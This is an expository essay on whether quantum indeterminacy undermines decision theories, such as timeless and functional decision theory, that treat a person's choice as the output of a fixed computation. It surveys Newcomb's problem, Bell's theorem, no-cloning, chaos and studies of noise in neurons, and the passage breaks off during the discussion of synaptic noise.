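# Quantum indeterminacy and the model of human decisions as a fixed computation

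## What does it mean to treat a person's decision as a fixed computation?

Decision theory is about how someone ought to choose when the results of the available acts are uncertain. Many of its disputes concern how to estimate those results. An unusual answer, shared by one family of theories, is that a person should regard the choice as the output of a computation and ask how the world would go under each possible output. The same computation may run in more than one place. A copy of the person also carries it out, and so, in effect, does anyone who predicts the person by working through the same reasoning.

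Quantum mechanics seems to conflict with this picture. The quantum state of a physical system generally fixes only the probabilities of measurement results. Brains are physical systems, so even the complete state of a person's brain may not determine what they will do next. A computation with a single output then seems a poor description of a decision that could have more than one outcome. How serious this difficulty is depends on what the theories claim, and they were developed around one puzzle.

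### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in box B only if it predicted one-boxing. Nothing can now change what is in box B.

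| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor has an excellent record but need not be infallible. According to *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), Nozick asked only for high accuracy because he wanted to keep time travel and backward causation out of the puzzle.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn one had performed. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A player who learns that she has one-boxed can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she learns that she has two-boxed, she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so under EDT she should one-box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. Her choice cannot change what is already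 in the boxes, so taking both brings $1,000 more, whatever the probability that box B is full. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, supposes that box B has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can already see whether the million is there. Causal theorists admit that one-boxers leave richer, but reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrationality.

EDT has a problem too, which Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates with an invented medical study. In the study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who do not. A gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum, but gum itself protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of abstainers. Among non-carriers, the figures are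 8% and 11%. Chewing is therefore the better act whether or not one has the gene, but plain EDT advises against it because chewing is evidence of having the gene. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends both taking the single box and chewing the gum, and he called it timeless decision theory (TDT).

### Two calculators

The theory starts from a point about arithmetic. Someone places one calculator in Outer Mongolia and another on Neptune, and sets both to compute 678 × 987 and display the result at the same moment. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. An observer has already checked both machines transistor by transistor, but has not done the multiplication. A reliable source tells her the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of 50%.

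She also expects the two displays to match, which is awkward to represent in a causal diagram, the usual tool. In these diagrams, nodes stand for variables and arrows for influences. They rest on the Markov condition, which requires, roughly, that once we know the direct causes of two separate variables, our remaining uncertainty about one is unrelated to our remaining uncertainty about the other.

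Dice obey the condition, as we can see if two sites receive sealed copies of a single die roll and an assistant at each site adds a fresh roll to the number in the envelope. The two sums are correlated because they share that number, but anyone who already knows it learns nothing about the sum on Neptune from the sum in Mongolia. With the calculators, the observer already knows the physical state of both machines, yet the displays remain correlated in her mind. A diagram that contained only physical causes would have to treat the displays as independent, and so give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, to Mongolia showing 669,186 and Neptune showing 669,168. No sensible person would bet on that basis. Yudkowsky remarks that one would not pay ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if that mismatch occurred.

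Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the output of the abstract computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The observer's uncertainty about both screens comes from her uncertainty about the product. The node represents her ignorance of what follows from facts she already has, so a being who saw every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need the node. Yudkowsky denies that the multiplication exists somewhere and acts on the screens.

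### Andy and his simulation

Yudkowsky then treats a decision the same way as the product. Andy is an "upload", a human mind running on a computer that can copy its own state exactly. (Readers who doubt that human minds could run on a computer can suppose that Andy belongs to another species whose minds do.) He arrives at 7 a.m. The experimenters copy him and his surroundings, run the copy, and play it a recording that says they have already filled box B or left it empty and asks for a choice. They put the million in box B if the copy one-boxes and leave it empty if the copy two-boxes. At 8 a.m. Andy himself hears the recording and chooses.

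By then the box is closed and Andy has no causal influence over it, as the causal theorist insists. But unless a cosmic ray strikes a transistor, Andy and his simulation must give the same answer, just as the two calculators must. An outsider who has examined Andy's entire state at 7 a.m., but lacks the computing power to work out what he will decide, is like the observer who has not done the sum. She should draw a node for the output of Andy's decision process, with one arrow to what Andy does at 8 and another to what the simulation does, and through that to the contents of the box. If she thinks it 60% likely that Andy will one-box, she must also think it 60% likely that box B is full.

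Andy can apply this diagram to his own choice, and Yudkowsky's complaint against CDT is that its followers don't do this. He imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. When the next player takes only box B, Bob readily predicts that it contains a million dollars. On his own turn, Bob treats his choice as unconnected to the prediction, and so abandons, for his own case alone, the model he used for everyone else. Someone who follows TDT keeps the model. She considers each output her computation might have, asks how good the world would be if the computation gave that output wherever it runs, and gives the best one. LessWrong's wiki entry *Timeless decision theory* summarizes this in the slogan that people should decide as if determining the output of the abstract computation they implement. Andy one-boxes, as his simulation already did, and collects the million.

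A causal theorist can answer that this is the wrong way to imagine taking one box. Suppose a player was going to take both boxes, but some outside force, unknown to the predictor, pressed the one-box button for her. She would find box B empty and leave with nothing. On the causal view, that is what would happen if she took box B alone. Yudkowsky concedes that experiment cannot settle the matter. Both sides correctly predict the result of the choice a player actually makes, and they disagree only about choices that nobody made.

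### What is fixed, and what is not

Yudkowsky's distinction between an algorithm and a computation helps prevent a misunderstanding of the word "fixed". An algorithm is a procedure whose output varies with its inputs, such as "multiply by X". Setting X to 987 and supplying 678 as the input gives a computation, which has nothing left to fill in and so always has the same output.

A person's way of making up her mind corresponds to the algorithm. The computation is that algorithm plus all its inputs on a particular occasion, including what she believes about the boxes and the predictor, what she wants, and what she has just heard. If she becomes convinced that the predictor is a fraud, she carries out a different computation, which may have a different result. The model therefore allows people to learn, change their minds and surprise their friends. It requires only that an exact set of beliefs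 combined with an exact procedure for deciding has one output. In Newcomb's problem, that output is two-boxing under CDT and one-boxing under EDT or TDT.

Deliberation still has a purpose under this model. A person weighing her options imagines her computation having several different outputs. Only one of them is logically possible, but she does not yet know which. She has to deliberate to find out, just as someone has to multiply 678 by 987 to find the product, even though it was always going to be 669,186.

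Yudkowsky applies this view to a variant of the puzzle that Martin Gardner published in 1974. Box B is now transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large whole number on it. The player receives the million if the number is prime, but she has no means of testing it. The predictor chose a prime only if the forecast was one-boxing. Gardner observed that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change her own decision either, if changing it means making it other than what it is. He would speak of determining the future instead of changing it. He concludes that a person's decision determines the outcome "whether her decision is itself deterministic or not". This suggests that he did not think the theory depended on determinism, although his argument up to that point relies on deterministic examples throughout.

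### Functional decision theory

The successor to TDT keeps the central idea and states it more simply. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that a rational agent treats her choice as the result of a fixed mathematical function, whose task is to work out which of its own possible outputs would lead to the best result. They set functional decision theory (FDT) beside its rivals by writing all three as rules for maximising an expected value. Let V be the value of the outcome, E an expectation and a an act. Leaving out the terms for what the agent has observed, the quantities to maximise are:

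- EDT: E(V | act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(output of one's decision function = a))

The vertical bar in the line for EDT means "given the news that". The operator "do" means setting a variable by hand and recalculating everything downstream of it in the diagram, while leaving everything upstream unchanged. In CDT the variable is a bodily movement, and the prediction is not downstream of it. In FDT the variable is the result of a function, and the prediction is downstream of it because the predictor's model of the player yields the same result. With a 99% predictor, the FDT calculation gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures as the EDT calculation.

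Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even if they are far apart and have different designs. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the match is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen green. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something different if the display had been different.

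This is how FDT distinguishes the predictor from the gene in the gum example. When a person imagines deciding differently, she should imagine the prediction changing too, because a good predictor models her reasoning, but she should hold her genes fixed because they do not. FDT still has two unsolved problems. It requires people to reason about what would be true if a function had an output that it logically cannot have, and there is no agreed account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares also have no general method for discovering which things in the world subjunctively depend on a given function, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

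### Choice in Drescher's deterministic world

The idea that choosing is a kind of computation is older than either theory. The computer scientist Gary Drescher set out his version in *Good and Real* (2006), and Drescher (2009) explained it with a simulated world in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. A program specifies how that world begins and how to calculate each later moment, so nothing in it could turn out otherwise. An inhabitant of the world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, prefers the fruit, and goes right. Drescher holds that choosing consists of this process. He thinks that saying the inhabitant made no choice because the program had settled the result in advance is like saying a computer never really adds up a list of numbers because the total was settled in advance.

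Drescher's argument for one-boxing relies much more on determinism. He assumes that each state of the universe permits only one future, and he defines a property P. A state has P if the laws of physics, applied to it, imply that Drescher's right hand is raised a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his hand. Raising it does not alter or cause anything in the past, but he cannot raise it and reasonably expect the past state to have lacked P. He says that Newcomb's problem uses the same relation, so a player who one-boxes can conclude that the predictor took a snapshot of a state that leads to one-boxing.

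The example of the hand fails without determinism. If the state a billion years ago gave only some probability to his raising his hand, then that state lacked P, even if he does raise it. Drescher said the real universe is "at least deterministic enough" for the conclusions that matter to carry over, and that a little randomness does no harm to choice. He did not claim that the universe is fully deterministic, and he left open how much determinism is enough.

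### The quantum objection

The objection is that all of these examples concern agents whose present state determines what they will do, and people may not be such agents. Andy runs on deterministic hardware by stipulation. Yudkowsky knew that thermal fluctuations affect real brains, and he first imagined a world in which pseudo-random numbers replace those fluctuations. A computer generates such numbers by a rule and can generate the same ones again, so a copied brain would repeat itself exactly. He called this a strong requirement and later relaxed it, as he had promised.

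Suppose instead that the complete state of a woman at 7 a.m. gives her a 70% chance of one-boxing at 8, and that no further fact would let an observer predict her choice. The node in the diagram was supposed to represent the single output of her computation, but it is no longer clear that there is a single output, because a perfect copy of her, put through an identical hour, might choose differently.

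Suppose each calculator were replaced by a device that displays one of two numbers depending on a quantum event, and the two events were unrelated. An observer who had inspected both devices completely would still be unsure what either would display. Unlike with the calculators, she would have no reason to expect a match, and she should assign a particular mismatch a probability of 25%. Calculation could not reduce her uncertainty, which is the kind people have about dice, so a shared node would misrepresent it. Yudkowsky grants in a footnote that quantum physics complicates his account of the dice considerably. As he understands the physics, it remains generally true that someone who has completely observed a variable will learn nothing more about it from events elsewhere. If human choices were like these devices, a predictor and a player would have no common output, and the argument for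 one-boxing that relies on a common output would fail.

That conclusion comes too fast, because the objection slides between four properties that can come apart.

A choice is *determined* if the prior state of the world and the laws of nature permit only one result, even if nobody knows that state or could use it to predict the choice. This is the property that quantum mechanics most directly appears to rule out.

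A choice is *predictable* if a forecaster can reach a usefully accurate answer with the information and time she has. Many determined events fail this test. Yudkowsky takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes the example of a churning barrel with 30 red balls and 10 white ones. The collisions may follow exact laws, but nobody can track them, so the best available forecast for the next draw is a 75% chance of red. Drescher likewise points out that assuming a being who could photograph a player's surroundings in minute detail, and simulate them faster than they unfold, "goes beyond a mere stipulation of determinism". A choice can also be predictable without being determined. Anyone can forecast that a starving person in the desert will accept a glass of water and a steak, and the forecast is no worse if physics leaves some minute chance of a refusal. Newcomb's problem does not need the player's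 choice to be determined, only predictable, because Nozick asked for less than perfect accuracy.

Computability is a property of functions. A function is *computable* if some algorithm gives the right output for every input, regardless of how reliably any machine runs that algorithm. Multiplication is still computable even if a cosmic ray makes a calculator show the wrong product. A problem can also have a definite answer for every input without being computable. Any program given an input either eventually stops or runs forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine which will happen for every program and input. Whether a brain subject to random disturbance can still count as carrying out a computable function depends on how we describe the brain, and physics alone does not settle that.

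Finally, a choice is *reproducible* if a copy of the person in a copy of the situation would make the same choice. Andy's experiment depends on this. Determinism guarantees it in principle, but in practice someone must also be able to make the copy, and Yudkowsky notes that the human brain cannot write out its state to an external device. A predictor may not need a copy, however. When a schoolteacher told the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100, Gauss immediately saw that the total was 5,050, using a much shorter method than the teacher had in mind. If a person's reasoning allows similar shortcuts, a predictor can reach the person's answer without repeating every event in the brain that produced it.

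An undetermined choice could therefore still be highly predictable, and a brain could still give the same answer as its copy about the boxes even if no copy would match it in every detail. Whether human choices are like this depends on what quantum mechanics leaves undetermined and how much of that indeterminacy affects decisions.

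## What does quantum mechanics say cannot be predicted?

The easiest example of what quantum mechanics cannot predict is where a single photon, a particle of light, will be detected after it meets a half-silvered mirror. The mirror reflects half of a bright beam and lets the other half through, but a photon is never detected in halves. If there is a detector on each path, only one clicks, and nobody has found anything about the photon beforehand that shows which one it will be.

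Physicists describe the photon by its quantum state, or wave function. After the mirror, the state has a part on each path, and each part has a number called its amplitude. Under the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, the probability of finding the photon on a path is the square of the size of that path's amplitude. A half-silvered mirror makes both amplitudes 1/√2, so each detector has a probability of 1/2 of detecting the photon. With a mirror that produced amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the probabilities would be 36% and 64%.

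The state can also make a result certain. Suppose we remove the detectors and bring the two paths together at a second half-silvered mirror. If the path lengths are right, the two parts of the wave reinforce each other at one exit and cancel at the other, so the photon leaves by the same exit every time. If the wave had travelled along only one path, the photon would have a probability of 1/2 of leaving by each exit. So no state makes both the path and the exit certain.

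This is an example of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. In *Quantum Theory and Determinism*, the physicist Lev Vaidman (2014) argues that the principle does not prove that nature is random, though many people think it does. The principle shows that no quantum state contains definite values for both quantities, but further facts about the photon, which physicists call hidden variables, might determine every result.

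Until someone detects the photon, its state changes deterministically, following Schrödinger's equation. In the textbook account, only the measurement involves chance, when the state "collapses" to the part that matches the result. Textbooks do not define measurement precisely, and physicists disagree about what really happens during one.

### Bell's theorem

In 1964 John Bell, a physicist at CERN, proved that some kinds of hidden variables cannot exist. A later version of his argument, which Vaidman sets out, needs only multiplication. Three photons in a joint state travel to three distant laboratories, A, B and C. Each laboratory either checks which path its photon is on (measurement X) or adds a second mirror and checks the exit (measurement Y), and it records the result as +1 or −1. Each single result has a probability of 1/2, but quantum mechanics makes certain products of the results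 certain:

- X at A × X at B × X at C = −1
- X at A × Y at B × Y at C = +1
- Y at A × X at B × Y at C = +1
- Y at A × Y at B × X at C = +1

Suppose each photon has a predetermined result for each of the two measurements, and nothing done in the other laboratories affects it. The product of the four left-hand sides must then be +1, because each of the six results appears twice and the square of +1 or −1 is +1. But the right-hand sides multiply to −1, so no set of predetermined results fits the predictions.

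Most experiments have used pairs of particles and a related test, in which a certain combination of correlations cannot exceed 2 if the particles obey Bell's conditions. Quantum mechanics allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004), a 1998 experiment with stations 400 metres apart measured 2.73 ± 0.02, and experiments in 2015 closed the main remaining loopholes.

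Bell's theorem excludes any theory that combines three assumptions. The first is local causality, which means roughly that correlations between distant results must come from a shared past, with no influence travelling faster than light. The second is that each measurement has only one result, and the third is that the choice of what to measure is independent of the state of the particles. The version of the theorem behind the experiments doesn't assume that results are settled in advance, so it also excludes theories that meet all three assumptions but have particles respond at random. The theorem doesn't show that the results must be random, and Bell himself repeatedly pointed out that a working theory with hidden variables already existed.

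### Does the complete state of the world settle the result?

The main interpretations give up different assumptions, and they disagree about whether the photon could have gone the other way.

*Collapse theories* treat collapse as a physical process that happens by chance. In the best-known version, which Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986, every particle undergoes a random "hit" about once in 100 million years, which confines its wave function to a region about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. A lone photon or electron is almost never affected. But a detector's pointer might contain 10²⁰ particles, and about 30,000 of them would be hit every second. The particles' positions are so closely linked that one hit puts the whole pointer in one place. The location of the hit is random, with probabilities that follow the Born rule, so the complete state of the world before the measurement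 does not determine the result. These theories make slightly different predictions from standard quantum mechanics. Vaidman reports that experiments had ruled out the original version, because they did not find the small violations of energy conservation it implies, but that modified versions survived.

*Bohmian mechanics*, which Louis de Broglie first suggested in 1927 and David Bohm developed in 1952, gives every particle a definite position. The wave never collapses, and it guides the particles by an exact law. In Vaidman's account of the mirror, a particle that starts in the right half of its wave packet leaves to the right. The result looks random because nobody knows where in the packet the particle started. The quantum state and the positions together determine everything that will happen, but the theory violates local causality, because a particle's velocity can depend instantly on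 where distant particles are. This requires a preferred standard of simultaneity, which is hard to reconcile with relativity, and Vaidman thinks these drawbacks outweigh the theory's benefits.

In the *many-worlds interpretation*, which Vaidman favours, there is only the wave, and it always obeys Schrödinger's equation. The photon takes both paths, both detectors click, and the observer splits into two, one seeing each result. Here too, the complete state of the world determines what happens, which includes every result. The interpretation's main difficulty is explaining what a probability of 36% means if both results are sure to occur.

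*Superdeterminism* keeps single results and local causality but drops the assumption that experimenters' choices are independent of the particles they measure. Some common cause in the distant past fixes both what the experimenters measure and how the particles respond. In 1976, Shimony, Horne and Clauser showed that such an arrangement could produce any correlation. They imagined manufacturers who load the apparatus with prearranged results, and laboratory assistants who steer the physicists towards matching settings. They thought that anyone who took this seriously would have to dismiss every experiment that relies on random selection. One of the 2015 experiments chose its settings partly from the digits of π and from films such as *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, and a superdeterministic theory would have to link those to the photons. Supporters of superdeterminism answer that the laws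 of physics may forbid initial conditions without such a link.

| Interpretation | Does the complete state of the world settle what happens? | Could an observer inside the world beat the Born rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | No | No |
| Bohmian mechanics | Yes | No |
| Many-worlds | Yes, but every result occurs | No |
| Superdeterminism | Yes | Unclear, as physicists are still trying to build such a theory |

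The claim that quantum mechanics refutes determinism is therefore true on collapse theories and false on the other three views. Experiments might one day confirm a collapse theory, but they cannot distinguish Bohmian mechanics from standard quantum mechanics, because the two make the same predictions. *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020) claims more generally that adding variables can always turn an indeterministic model into a deterministic one.

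The last column of the table matters more for forecasting. In a Bohmian world, the photon's path is settled before the photon reaches the mirror. But Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí argue in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty* that observers in such a world face strict limits on what they can learn about particle positions, and that better instruments could not reduce those limits.

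A case that Vaidman works through with the three photons helps explain why. In it, the hidden positions make measurement Y at laboratory C give −1 if C measures first, but +1 if B has just made the same measurement. Someone at C who knew those positions could tell from a +1 that B had already measured, however far away B was, so she could receive messages faster than light. If no such messages are possible, she cannot know the positions well enough to improve on the Born rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bell’s Theorem* therefore warn that even "absolute randomness", in the sense cryptographers need, is compatible with deterministic physics.

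Someone who filled box B by predicting which way a photon would go at a half-silvered mirror would be right half the time, whether or not the photon's path was already settled.

### Copying a state, and measuring it closely enough

Even where the laws are deterministic, a predictor needs to know the state they apply to. Andy's experimenters copied him exactly, but copying an unknown quantum state exactly is impossible in quantum mechanics. This result is called the no-cloning theorem.

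The proof starts with a hypothetical machine that copies photons. Given a photon on the left path and a blank one, it produces two photons on the left, and it does the same for the right. Because Schrödinger's equation is linear, the machine must act on each part of a combined state as it would on that part alone. If we feed it a photon whose state is an equal combination of left and right, we get a combination of "both on the left" and "both on the right", so the two photons will always be found on the same side. True copies would be independent and would turn up on opposite sides half the time, so the machine has failed to copy the state.

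Measuring the original state doesn't reveal enough to build a copy, because a measurement yields only one result, which is not enough to work out the amplitudes, and it generally disturbs the state. Someone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare another, so the theorem rules out copying only unknown states. Ordinary computer memory can still be copied, because a stored 0 and a stored 1 differ so much that a machine can read them without disturbing them, which is why the experimenters could copy Andy. People disagree about whether a brain holds anything important to a choice in a form that cannot be copied.

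Chaos is an older obstacle to prediction, and has nothing to do with quantum mechanics. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. For example, suppose we repeatedly multiply a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drop the whole-number part. Each value completely determines the next. If the number starts at 0.314159265 but our instrument reads only six digits, 0.314159, our error is 0.000000265. After one step, the true value is 0.14159265 and our forecast is 0.14159. After six steps, the true value is 0.265 and our forecast is 0, because we have used up all the digits we measured. The error has grown a millionfold.

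In general, an initial error of size ε grows to about ε × e^(λt) after time t, where λ measures how chaotic the system is. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L, it lasts for a time of ln(L/ε)/λ. Because this time grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks, an instrument a million times more precise would extend the forecast in the example by only six steps.

Bell used a similar case to explain how a deterministic machine can serve as a source of random choices. If the machine's output depends on whether the millionth decimal digit of some input is odd or even, the output is fixed, but for practical purposes nobody can foresee it or learn anything about the past from it. Chaos can also make quantum uncertainty matter, because the initial error it amplifies may be one that no instrument can remove. Whether neurons amplify differences that small is an empirical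 question.

Chaos alone would not make a perfect copy diverge from the original. A computer that starts the multiplying rule twice from the same stored digits gets the same sequence both times. For the same reason, Yudkowsky could replace the thermal fluctuations in a brain with pseudo-random numbers and still have the copy repeat itself. The no-cloning theorem limits when anyone can make such a copy. If a collapse theory is true, even two brains in exactly the same state could diverge.

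### Why a deterministic agent cannot always predict itself

Prediction can also fail for reasons unrelated to measurement or chance. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Izolda Takács imagines a superintelligent predictor in a fully deterministic world. It must forecast whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon by pressing a red or blue button at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb, so the forecast is wrong every time, even though the predictor knows exactly how the circuit works and has unlimited computing power.

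The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the same idea to decisions in *A Turing test for free will*. He models a decision-maker as a computer program that answers yes or no to any problem within T steps, and counts silence as a no. Suppose a general method could forecast any such program's answer to any problem, also within T steps. We could then write a contrarian program that takes a program's description, forecasts how that program would respond to its own description, and answers the opposite. The method would also cover the contrarian program. Given its own description, the contrarian would have to answer yes if it answers no, and no if it answers yes. So no such method exists, and any method that works for every decision-maker must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. If there is no time limit, Turing's result about programs that may run forever implies that no method works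 for every case, however long it takes.

Lloyd thinks people feel free because they cannot in general know what they will decide until they go through the process of deciding, even if that process is deterministic. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a person deliberates to find out what her computation outputs.

Takács draws the stronger conclusion that the argument refutes "scientific determinism", which she defines as the claim that a predictor could in principle calculate every event in advance. If determinism means only that the prior state and the laws permit one result, the bulb argument does not refute it, because the predictor, the circuit and the wrong forecast can all be fully determined.

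The argument also threatens Newcomb's predictor less than it may seem to. According to Takács, the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers hold that the paradox needs a predictor inside the world, a forecast that reaches the agent, and an agent set on defying it. Newcomb's predictor keeps box B closed, so the forecast doesn't reach the player before she chooses. Another philosopher, Victor Gijsbers, replies that the agent doesn't need to be told the forecast if she can run the predictor's method herself. That is right, but to defeat the predictor this way, a player would have to finish the whole calculation before choosing.

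Lloyd says that many decisions may be predictable and that his proof shows only that some are not. He goes too far when he adds that nobody can take a shortcut through another's decision. For example, we can immediately predict the answer of a program that calculates for an hour and then always answers no. His limit also applies to the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a predictor with a faster computer could repeat every step of a player's reasoning and still finish first.

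## Can a quantum event in the brain change a decision?

Physicists and neuroscientists have made two different claims about quantum mechanics and the brain. The bolder claim is that the brain thinks with quantum states. Many particles would stay in a joint superposition, a combination of alternatives like the photon's two paths, for long enough to shape a thought. The more modest claim is that the brain works like other warm, wet systems, but random quantum events among its molecules disturb it. Either process could make a choice unpredictable, and an argument against the first does not rule out the second.

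### How long a superposition lasts in the brain

The two parts of a photon's state can cancel at an exit only if nothing else records which path the photon took. If a stray particle bounces off the photon differently depending on the path, the parts can no longer interfere, and the photon behaves as though it had taken one path or the other by chance. Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence.

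In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly decoherence would destroy a superposition in a neuron. The inside of a resting neuron is at about −0.07 volts relative to the outside. When the neuron fires, channels in its membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises to about +0.03 volts in a brief pulse called a spike. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have about a million sodium ions both inside and outside the membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A water molecule that collides with one of these ions effectively records the ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, so one collision with any of the million ions destroys the superposition. If each ion undergoes Λ collisions a second, N ions keep their superposition for about 1/(NΛ) seconds.

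Tegmark estimated that a neuron would lose its superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds from its ions colliding with water or other ions, and in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds from the electrical pull of nearby ions. A neuron takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds to fire. Even an imaginary neuron that moved only one ion would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

Tegmark also examined microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that microtubules in neurons act as quantum computers. Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance that travels along a tube and is in two places at once, and found that this superposition would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The disturbance would take about five million times as long to cross even a short tube.

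In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accepted that superpositions of firing and not firing are unlikely, but replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model of microtubules. In the Penrose–Hameroff theory, each protein in the tube is in a superposition of two shapes, and its atomic nuclei need to be displaced by only about the width of a nucleus, which is about ten million times less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark assumed. Survival time in his formula is inversely proportional to the separation, so this change alone makes it ten million times longer. They also corrected his treatment of the proteins' electric charge and allowed for the surrounding water, which weakens electrical forces. With these changes, they calculated a survival time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. If a gel of another protein, actin, shields bundles of microtubules, they put the time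 at 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, which is long enough to matter to a neuron.

They also objected that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter-lived superpositions at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, this objection assumes the wrong temperature regime for the decoherence. Both sides calculated how long a superposition would last, but neither measured it in a living neuron. Most of the difference between their results comes from the assumed separation, so the reply shows that Tegmark did not refute the Penrose–Hameroff theory as its supporters state it, but it provides no evidence that the theory is true.

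Some quantum effects can last longer in warm tissue than one might expect. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, gives the example of the European robin, which appears to sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of electrons in its retina. The joint quantum state of these pairs must last at least 100 microseconds. The reviewers knew of no evidence of anything similar in the human brain.

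A quantum computer in the microtubules would also have to pass its results to neurons. Tegmark argues that it would decohere as soon as it did so. A predictor would then face the same difficulty as with any quantum measurement, and could know only the probabilities. (Penrose's further claim that human thought is not computable is a separate matter.)

A neuron can still be unpredictable after decoherence. If a quantum event gives it a 50% chance of firing, the chance is still 50% after the superposition has gone. In an argument that Tegmark summarises, the physicist Henry Stapp described in 1993 how such a chance might spread. The brain could settle into any of a huge number of patterns of activity. The pattern it settles into may depend on a few synapses, the junctions between neurons, and what happens at a synapse depends on the positions of a few calcium atoms, which quantum mechanics leaves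 uncertain. The argument works without a lasting superposition, provided that each stage amplifies the differences or at least doesn't average them out.

### From molecules to a spike

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how soon quantum uncertainty takes over when objects keep colliding. They modelled the objects as balls of radius r that travel a distance l between collisions. A slight error in where two balls touch sends them off at slightly wrong angles, which makes a bigger error at the next collision. Each collision multiplies the error by about 1 + 2l/r. If Δb is the smallest initial error that Heisenberg's principle allows, the number of collisions before the error is as big as a ball is:

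n = ln(r/Δb) / ln(1 + 2l/r)

In a game of billiards, the quantum uncertainty Δb is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. But each collision multiplies it about seventyfold, so after eight collisions it is seriously uncertain which ball will be hit next.

| System | Smallest initial error (metres) | Collisions before quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 |
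| Billiards | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 |
| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fewer than 1 |
| Air | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Fewer than 1 |

For water, the initial error is almost half the radius of a molecule, so quantum uncertainty dominates before the first collision. The calculation treats water as a gas of billiard balls, which is a poor model of a liquid, but the margin is wide enough that a better model would probably give a similar answer. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that the random jostling of molecules in water is entirely quantum in origin.

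This jostling affects the neuron through its ion channels, single protein molecules that open and close partly at random as the surrounding water molecules hit them. A neuron has many channels, so much of the randomness should average out. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how much remains. They kept slices of rat cortex alive, used drugs to block signals from other neurons, and injected the same electric current into a cell many times, typically 25.

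When the current was constant, the first spike came at nearly the same moment in each trial, with a standard deviation of 0.62 milliseconds. Small errors added up, and by the end of the 0.9-second pulse the standard deviation was 31 milliseconds. Mainen and Sejnowski then used a current that fluctuated like a neuron's natural input. In their most reliable recordings from each of ten cells, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation of less than a millisecond, through the end of the trial. The fluctuations kept resetting the spike timing, so errors could not build up.

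A neuron that receives the same realistic input therefore produces nearly the same spikes, and most of the ion-channel noise averages out. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) reported evidence that the spiking mechanism is not noisy in living animals either. But the averaging is imperfect, and Mainen and Sejnowski occasionally saw a spike appear, disappear or move by tens of milliseconds from one trial to the next. Sometimes one such change disrupted several later spikes.

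### From one spike to a network

Mainen and Sejnowski had blocked signals from other neurons, which removed what is probably the largest source of noise. A spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release a vesicle, a tiny packet of the chemical that carries the signal to the next neuron. According to *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019), one type of connection between rat neurons releases a vesicle about half the time in slices, and perhaps only 10% of the time in a living animal. Release depends on so few molecules that their randomness doesn't average out at a single synapse.

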